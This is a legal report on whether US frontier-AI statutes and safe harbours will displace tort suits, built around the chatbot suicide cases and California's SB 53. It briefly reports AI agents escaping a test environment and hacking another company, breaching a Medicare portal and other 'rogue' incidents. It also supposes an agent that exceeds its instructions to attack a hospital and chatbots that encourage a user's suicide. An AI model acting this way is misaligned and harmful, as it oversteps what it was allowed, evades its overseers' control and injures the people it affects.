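# Whether legislation will displace common-law tort for frontier AI harms

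## Tort suits against AI developers and what it means for a statute to displace them

In the United States, people harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually sue its developer under tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges made most of this law case by case, long before chatbots were sold. Since 2024, families have used it to sue chatbot companies, mostly over suicides and mental illness, and their suits have produced the first rulings on what an AI developer owes the public.

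Congress and the state legislatures are writing statutes for frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Some would leave tort suits alone, while others would narrow them, bar them or replace them with a different remedy. In this report, a statute displaces tort law when it stops an injured person from bringing or winning a tort claim, or gives that person a statutory remedy instead.

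### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a tort suit, the injured person (the plaintiff) asks a court to make the defendant pay damages, without needing a prosecutor or regulator to agree. Negligence and product liability are the main claims in litigation against AI developers.

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. To win, a plaintiff must prove all four of its elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of reasonable care, the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done, the breach caused the injury, and the plaintiff suffered actual damage. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is close enough for the law to count ("proximate cause"). If the defendant broke a safety statute, many courts accept the violation as proof or evidence of carelessness, a rule called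 negligence per se.

Under strict product liability, which most states accept for at least some defects, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the resulting injuries even if it was careful. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of a thousand. A design defect affects every unit. To prove one, the plaintiff typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, though some states, including California, also let a plaintiff show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk when a warning would have reduced it. Manufacturing defects rarely come up in AI cases because every user of a given model gets the same software, so plaintiffs concentrate on design and warnings.

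### Why a legislature can change it

State courts make tort law, so there are in effect fifty versions of it. Florida's supreme court, for example, expanded product liability without a vote by the legislature. In 1976 it adopted strict product liability from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, and in the same case extended the rule to bystanders injured by a product. In 1994 it extended the rule to companies that lease products out. Federal judges also hear many tort suits, usually because the parties come from different states, but they apply state law and have to predict what the state's courts would say.

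A state statute takes precedence over the state's common-law tort rules, and under the US Constitution a valid federal statute takes precedence over both. State constitutions can limit a legislature's power to displace tort law. In *Kluger v. White* (1973), the Florida Supreme Court held that the legislature may not abolish an established right to sue for an injury unless it provides a reasonable alternative or shows an overpowering public necessity. State constitutional limits like this one do not bind Congress.

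### The Garcia ruling

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent chatbot case in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional or real people. According to the complaint, he became dependent on one character, withdrew from his family and exchanged messages with it moments before his death. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had previously employed both founders and which supplied the company's cloud computing.

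In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on a motion to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) and let nearly all of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway did not decide what the chatbots did to Setzer or whether they caused his death.

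The defendants argued that strict product liability could not apply because Character.AI was a service. Some precedent supported them, since courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products, and have rejected claims that a video game or the *Dungeons & Dragons* books led someone to violence or death. Garcia objected both to the content of the conversations and to design choices: the app did not verify ages, offered no way to report problems or screen out indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects of that sort, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within the app.

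That distinction will be hard to maintain in practice. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects, but a plaintiff could make the same argument about almost any chatbot conversation. A defendant can answer that the words caused the harm, whatever the design.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty. Florida law does not ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Conway instead found a duty in the Florida Supreme Court's general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must take precautions. The complaint cited warnings by Google's own employees that people would read too much meaning into machine-written text. This reasoning does not depend on the user being a child or the product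 being a companion chatbot. By the same logic, a developer that releases a powerful model after its own tests reveal a specific danger has created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold, so early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She left open whether the First Amendment protects AI output.

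Other claims survived on narrower grounds. Garcia's failure-to-warn claim went forward because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Her negligence per se claim rested on a Florida criminal statute about simulated sexual activity transmitted to children, and it survived mainly because neither side had properly argued whether the statute covered text conversations. Google remained a defendant on the theories that it had supplied a component of a defective product and that it had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing. Conway relied on allegations that the product would not have existed without Google's technology and specialised computing. If other courts follow her, liability could reach companies that supply models or computing power for someone else's product. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because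 the alleged conduct was not outrageous by Florida's standard and was not directed at Garcia.

Lawyers quickly read more into the decision than a single trial judge's ruling can support. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its account *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Among the decision's critics, the free-speech group FIRE called the First Amendment analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that intermediate victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also saw a chance that such suits would overwhelm the AI industry.

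No appellate court ruled on the matter. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, and the parties settled in January 2026. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the deal covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) quoted the court notice, in which the parties asked for time to draft formal documents. Other courts may therefore find Conway's order persuasive but do not have to follow it, and no jury heard the evidence.

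Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company, once worth $1 billion, blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In early December it announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval. A bankruptcy filing normally freezes suits against the company and leaves claimants to share what remains with its other creditors. People who sue can recover only what the defendant can pay, and that limit will matter more for larger disasters.

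### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it later gave him detailed help with his plans and isolated him from his family, that the product was defective, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about.

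OpenAI's answer, summarised in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, suggests how developers will defend such claims. The company denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, saying that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it and that, by his own account, people around him had ignored his cries for help. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken terms of service that forbid seeking advice on self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act. A court usually needs evidence, and often a jury, to decide such disputes over causation and misuse.

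Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) raised the prospect of a mass tort, in which courts handle many similar injury claims together. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve California cases, including Raine, before a single judge in San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI supported the petition. The Raine family opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate in a murder case described below. Murphy also paused discovery motions and challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over.

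In the petition, the plaintiffs allege several design defects: a persistent memory that stored intimate details, mannerisms that conveyed human empathy, a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions, a push to keep conversations going, and availability at all hours. Of the eight cases the petition discusses, five involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and four include claims of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) fairly describes the suits as traditional product liability theories applied to a new technology, since the plaintiffs are not asking for a new tort.

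By August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, whose suits now also name Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product under California law, no trial date in Raine, and no verdict or appellate decision in any of the chatbot suits.

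### From self-harm to harm to others

Plaintiffs continue to file new suits, some of which differ considerably from Garcia and Raine. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another October suit, the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents rely partly on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which made copyright a limit that users could not override but treated medical advice more loosely. This argument is a good way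 to plead an alternative design because it takes the safer design from OpenAI's own rules.

In November the parents of a 13-year-old sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which they say helped their daughter plan her suicide; she did not attempt it. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that they bring common-law claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, as well as a statutory claim under California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026.

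The cases closest to the worries about frontier AI involve chatbot users who attacked other people. Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Her estate is suing in the coordinated California cases, and his estate is suing in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers without ruling on the merits (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025).

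Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI. The company told a Florida federal court in October 2026 that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has since asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling in this case would be more relevant to catastrophic misuse than anything in Garcia, because a criminal's free choice came between the model's output and the victims' injuries.

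OpenAI's point about factual information has legal precedent. FIRE compares the AI suits with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting its encyclopedia. FIRE argues that if developers had to pay for every piece of advice that went wrong, they would restrict the practical information that users value most. But it concedes that an AI system can also act as a companion or as an agent that takes actions, and that the First Amendment may treat those functions differently.

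The closest evidence of how juries might view these suits comes from social media litigation. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars, and on 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge distinguished harm caused by the platform's design features from harm caused by content. This reasoning resembles Conway's. Meta expects to win on appeal under the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Section 230 should matter less for chatbots, because their words come from the developer's own system.

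Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Public officials control these consumer-protection cases, which do not replace a family's own claim for damages.

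### Six things a statute can do to a tort claim

A legislature that takes up AI liability has six basic options:

1. Abolish the claim, so that nobody can sue for that kind of harm.
2. Override it from the federal level, so that states may no longer apply their own tort law (preemption).
3. Grant conditional immunity, so that a developer escapes liability if it meets stated requirements, such as publishing a safety plan or passing an outside audit (a safe harbour).
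4. Change what the plaintiff must prove, for instance by defining reasonable care or shifting the burden of proof, which can help either side.
5. Replace it with a statutory claim, which has its own conditions and its own limits on damages.
6. Leave it untouched, ideally in express words (a savings clause), since silence invites defendants to argue that the statute implies more than it states.

One bill can combine several of these. It might create a new right to sue over one harm and preempt state claims over another, and readers can seldom tell this from its title. The effect depends on the claim someone wants to bring. The three invented cases below serve as tests. In each, the defendant is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most powerful models.

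### Three claims

In the first case, a 16-year-old talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several months, initially about homework. The chatbot later discusses suicide with him, discourages him from confiding in his parents, and never alerts anyone. He dies by suicide, and his parents sue for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The case closely follows the allegations in Raine, and the parties will dispute causation, misuse and whether the chatbot's words are protected speech.

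In the second, a business customer gives a routine job to an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself. The agent goes beyond its instructions, breaks into a hospital's network and disables the patient records. Three patients suffer lasting injuries because their treatment comes too late, and the hospital spends $40 million on recovery. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

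Neither the hospital nor its patients agreed to the developer's terms of service, so a defence like the one in Raine would not apply to them. The patients have the more conventional claim, for physical injury. The hospital's claim may fail under the economic loss rule, which many courts use to deny tort damages for purely financial harm. Both the patients and the hospital also have to show what the developer, and not only its customer, should have done differently, because an AI agent is not a legal person and nobody can sue it.

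The third is a mass poisoning. A man with no scientific training bypasses a model's safeguards, gets help he could not easily have found elsewhere, and poisons a city's food supply. Sixty people die and hundreds fall ill. The poisoner has no money, so the families sue the developer for negligence, alleging that its own tests had shown before release that the safeguards were weak. The developer replies that the poisoner's crime broke the chain of causation, much as OpenAI argues over the Florida shooting. The families' best answer is that the safeguards existed to prevent exactly this kind of crime. Even if a jury agrees with them, the damages could exceed what some developers can pay.

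## State frontier AI laws that give victims no right to sue

California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes aimed at disasters like the hospital attack and the mass poisoning. All three require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and rely on the state attorney general to punish violations. The statutes give victims no new right to sue, but they leave existing tort claims in place. A developer that violates one of the statutes may find those claims harder to defend against.

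### What the three laws require

The oldest of the three is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). As enacted, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties and all the fines apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

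A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, handles the risks it finds, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

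Developers must also publish a report with each new model, avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents". But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company can comply by promising little in its framework and doing what it promised.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, and amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

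New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July (Legal Examiner, *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027*). The Illinois act's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party.

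| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
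| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, and Congress could still override all three laws.

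### What the texts say about lawsuits

A private right of action lets an injured person sue over a violation of the statute that grants it. Some narrower AI statutes include one, but the frontier laws give none to victims. California's frontier law does let employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers.

New York's law states that nothing in it shall "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" over violations, and Illinois's law has a similar sentence. California's law has no such sentence and provides only that its fine "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General".

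That silence is unlikely to help plaintiffs. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a person injured by a violation of a state statute can sue under it only if the legislature intended to create that right. The court found no such intent in a labour statute on tips, so a card dealer could not sue his employer under it. The National Law Review likewise interprets SB 53 as giving only whistleblowers a private right of action.

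All three statutes also contain nearly the same savings clause. In California's version, the new duties are "cumulative", meaning that they add to what other law already requires, and they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The clause does not mention tort, but a negligence claim is a right under existing law and damages are a remedy, so a developer would struggle to argue that the clause excludes them.

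The New York State Senate's text adds that a developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for an injury. Defendants could make that argument without this provision. Its inclusion suggests that New York's legislators expected people to sue over AI disasters, since it would have little purpose otherwise.

### Withholding a right to sue and taking one away

Readers can easily confuse a law that creates no right to sue with a law that abolishes an existing one. The Legal Examiner correctly tells consumers that individuals have no right to sue over AI harm "under SB 315", but anyone who misses that qualifier will conclude that Illinois bars AI victims from suing at all.

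Defendants have argued that a statute that gives victims no right to sue also bars their common-law claims over the same conduct. Financial firms made this argument about New York's Martin Act, a securities-fraud statute enforced by the state attorney general, after the state's highest court held in 1987 that investors could not sue under it. Several judges agreed with the firms, but the highest court rejected the argument in *Assured Guaranty v. J.P. Morgan Investment Management* (2011). It reasoned that nothing in the act's text abolished common-law claims, and that an overlap between those claims and the attorney general's powers was not enough to do so. The RAISE Act has a similar enforcement structure and, unlike the Martin Act, an express savings clause.

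*Assured Guaranty* applied a general rule of interpretation, under which courts presume that a legislature has not abolished common law unless it makes that intention clear. The California Supreme Court stated the rule in *California Association of Health Facilities v. Department of Health Services* (1997), and the US Supreme Court applied a similar one to federal statutes in *United States v. Texas* (1993). Legislators write statutes against a background of judge-made law, so a statute that does not mention a common-law rule usually leaves it in place. Clear words override the presumption, and a court may also infer an intention to abolish a common-law rule from a statute that cannot operate alongside it.

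California has a further rule for statutes that come with their own remedies. If a statute adds a remedy for a wrong that the common law already recognised, plaintiffs can generally choose between the statutory and common-law remedies. The statutory remedy is generally exclusive if the statute creates a new right and a detailed scheme for enforcing it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990), where two employees accused the doctor they worked for of sexual harassment. It rejected his argument that they could use only the remedies in the state's anti-discrimination statute.

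The common law never required a company to publish a frontier AI framework or send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, as SB 53 does, so under this rule only the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to do so. A family whose only complaint is that a developer published its framework late will therefore lose. A family that sues over a death caused by a careless release, however, relies on the duty to take reasonable care not to injure people, which is much older than SB 53.

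### Using a violation to prove negligence

Section 669 of California's Evidence Code contains the state's version of negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can show carelessness. A court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. All four conditions are met when a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The driver can rebut the presumption by showing he did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

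The plaintiff does not need a private right of action under the statute, because she is suing for negligence and using the statute only to prove one element of it. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific safety duty can establish carelessness by itself, while in Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of carelessness that the jury may accept or reject.

SB 53 fits this doctrine poorly because most of its duties concern documents. A missing document seldom injures anyone, and a plaintiff would have to show that somebody would have read it and prevented the harm. The statute's purpose is also disputable. In its findings, the California Legislature said it intended to create more transparency, but added that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". Developers can cite the transparency goal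 to argue that SB 53 exists to inform the public, while plaintiffs can cite the reference to due care as a sign that the legislature expected an ordinary duty of care to apply alongside the statute.

A developer's duty to follow its own framework offers plaintiffs a better argument. Suppose the developer in the mass poisoning had promised not to release a model until its safeguards passed a particular test, then released it after they failed. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53 and would be directly connected to the deaths. Helping someone make a chemical weapon is also one of the dangers the statute lists. But more precise promises make violations easier to prove, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

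Even where negligence per se fails, a plaintiff can show the jury the developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions the developer considered reasonable.

The plaintiff must still prove causation. In New York and Illinois, developers will also argue that negligence per se amounts to the private right of action that the legislature refused to create. Some New York courts have accepted that argument about other statutes. The doctrine probably would not help the parents of the 16-year-old, because a chatbot's conversations with one suicidal user fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

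### Borrowing a violation under California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition, even one that has no private right of action. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for instance, the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the laws against such sales gave it no right to sue.

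A private plaintiff could argue that a developer that ignores its own framework breaks SB 53 and therefore violates California's unfair-competition law. The developer would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement to the attorney general, but the word "only" in SB 53 applies to suits for the fine, and a private plaintiff would be seeking a court order instead. The California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that an unfair-competition claim can rest on a statute that gives private plaintiffs no right to sue, unless a statute actually forbids the private suit or permits the conduct. No court appears to have applied these rules to SB 53.

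Two limits make this law a poor substitute for tort. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. They also cannot recover damages, even for an injury or a death. A court can order the defendant to stop the practice or to return money it took from the plaintiff.

A suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 tests how much private groups can do within those limits. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits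 Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

The complaint opens with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes the developers' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Press accounts suggest that the suit relies on an older body of law than SB 53. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes the alleged wrong as endangering public health and interfering with the use of property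 such as computer systems, which is close to the California Civil Code's definition of nuisance. Neither account mentions SB 53, which would be of limited use to these plaintiffs because it does not forbid training a more capable model. At most, a court enforcing it could make a developer publish accurate documents and follow its own framework.

The companies will probably argue first that the nonprofits do not meet the requirement of lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News, the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) gives that theory good support. In that case, a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the California Supreme Court accepted such spending as a loss, provided that the organisation was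 pursuing an existing mission and did not count the cost of the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits will need records that separate their ordinary work on AI from their preparations to sue.

The order the plaintiffs want is a bigger obstacle, because California courts have sometimes declined to decide unfair-competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy or take over a regulator's work. Deciding whether five companies may continue to develop frontier AI looks like that kind of task, and a judge could accept much of the plaintiffs' evidence and still leave the decision to the legislature. Even a complete victory would not compensate anyone an AI system had already injured.

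California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later over the same July incident, in which the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

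Only Bonta can collect fines under SB 53, but neither of those accounts mentions a claim under it, nor does the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The statute's narrow definitions may be part of the reason. If a runaway model injures nobody and causes no catastrophic damage, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

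### The hospital's claim under SB 53

Suppose the hospital attack happens in California and the agent runs on a large frontier developer's model. The three injured patients can sue for negligence without mentioning SB 53. They would allege that the developer should have restricted the agent's access to outside networks, tested it for this behaviour or monitored it while it worked. They could add a claim for defective design, but the developer would dispute that an AI agent is a product.

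The hospital can make similar allegations, but its $40 million loss is mostly financial, so the economic loss rule is an obstacle. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when it refused to let businesses near a gas leak sue in negligence for purely economic losses. The hospital would have to argue that disabling its records damaged its property. SB 53 does not change the rule.

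The next step is to look for a violation. Three injuries and $40 million are far below SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe, but its separate definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. The statute does not define loss of control. An agent that exceeds its instructions and breaks into a hospital seems to qualify, although the developer might argue that its customer had set the agent up badly.

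If the event qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose the developer's staff notice the intrusion on Monday morning and realise that patients are in danger, but tell nobody until Thursday, a day after the patients are injured. A call to the authorities by the Tuesday morning deadline might have given the hospital time to send the patients elsewhere. The missed deadline would be their best argument for negligence per se, because the 24-hour rule exists to protect people in immediate danger. The argument would fail if the injuries had happened on Monday afternoon, because a report made on time could still have come too late.

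The patients might also find that the developer broke a commitment in its framework, such as requiring human approval before an agent enters an outside network. The developer would object that the framework deals with catastrophes and that this attack was not one. The patients would answer that SB 53 lists cyberattacks without human oversight among the dangers it covers, and that the same safeguard would have stopped a small attack or a large one. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

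The patients can still win even if the developer fully complied with SB 53. Compliance with a safety statute is generally evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof of it, and SB 53 does not make compliance a defence. The patients would have to prove carelessness from the developer's tests, internal messages and design choices, as they would have before 2026.

SB 53 also affects what the patients and the hospital can find out. The framework and the report on the model are public, apart from redactions. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so they cannot get one by asking the Office of Emergency Services. The exemption does not prevent a court from ordering the developer to hand over its copy during a lawsuit.

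The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, but SB 53 gives victims no share of that money. The hospital could probably meet the lost-money requirement of the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an order against the developer. It could not recover its $40 million that way, because it never paid the developer anything that a court could order returned.

From January 2027, the patients would have much the same claims in New York or Illinois, but the provisions denying a private right of action in those states' laws would make the claims more difficult. Illinois's audits may give them better evidence, because from 2028 large developers there must publish a redacted copy of each audit report, including the auditor's assessment of their internal controls. If an auditor had criticised the developer's control over its agents a year before the attack, the patients could use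 the report to show that the developer knew about the problem.

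## Safe harbours: immunity or a defence in return for disclosure or certification

A developer can comply fully with California's SB 53 and still lose a negligence suit. A safe harbour would protect a developer that met its conditions. Since 2025, members of Congress and of several state legislatures have proposed safe harbours for AI. The best-known bills either stalled or lost their protection against tort suits before they passed.

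### Immunity, defences and evidence of care

Immunity is the strongest protection because it bars the claim. A judge can dismiss the suit without asking whether the developer was careless, and often before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents.

An affirmative defence requires the developer to prove that it met the safe harbour's conditions, for example that its model held a certificate on the day of the injury. If it does, it wins even if the plaintiff has proved negligence. A rebuttable presumption requires the court to assume something in the developer's favour, such as that it took reasonable care, until the plaintiff produces enough evidence to the contrary.

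The presumption's effect depends heavily on how much evidence is needed to rebut it. If any contrary evidence is enough, the presumption has little effect, because a plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. If the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, the presumption is close to immunity.

Without a safe harbour, compliance with a safety rule is only evidence of care. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a jury can find a defendant negligent despite compliance if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless. Section 4 of the Restatement's later volume on product liability has a similar rule for defective designs and warnings. Under the opposite rule, called the regulatory compliance defence, compliance defeats the claim.

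Courts treat industry standards much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer whose safety testing matches its competitors' therefore has a good argument under existing law but could still lose.

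### State rules that already favour compliant companies

Some states go further than the Restatement for ordinary products. In Texas, section 82.008 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design or labelling if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the injury. The plaintiff can overcome the presumption by proving either that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.

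The presumption can decide a case. In *American Honda Motor Co. v. Milburn* (2024), a paralysed passenger had persuaded a jury that a minivan's ceiling-mounted seat belt was defective. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the verdict because the belt complied with the federal standard and the passenger had not shown that the standard was inadequate.

Florida has a similar presumption for products that meet federal or state safety rules, but it also presumes that products that don't meet them are defective.

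Neither presumption helps frontier developers much yet, because there appear to be no mandatory federal safety standards for their models. If Congress created some, Texas's presumption could apply to AI without new Texas legislation, even if the federal law did not preempt state tort claims. A developer would then have to choose between invoking section 82.008, which covers product liability suits, and arguing that its model is not a product, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT in the Florida State University litigation.

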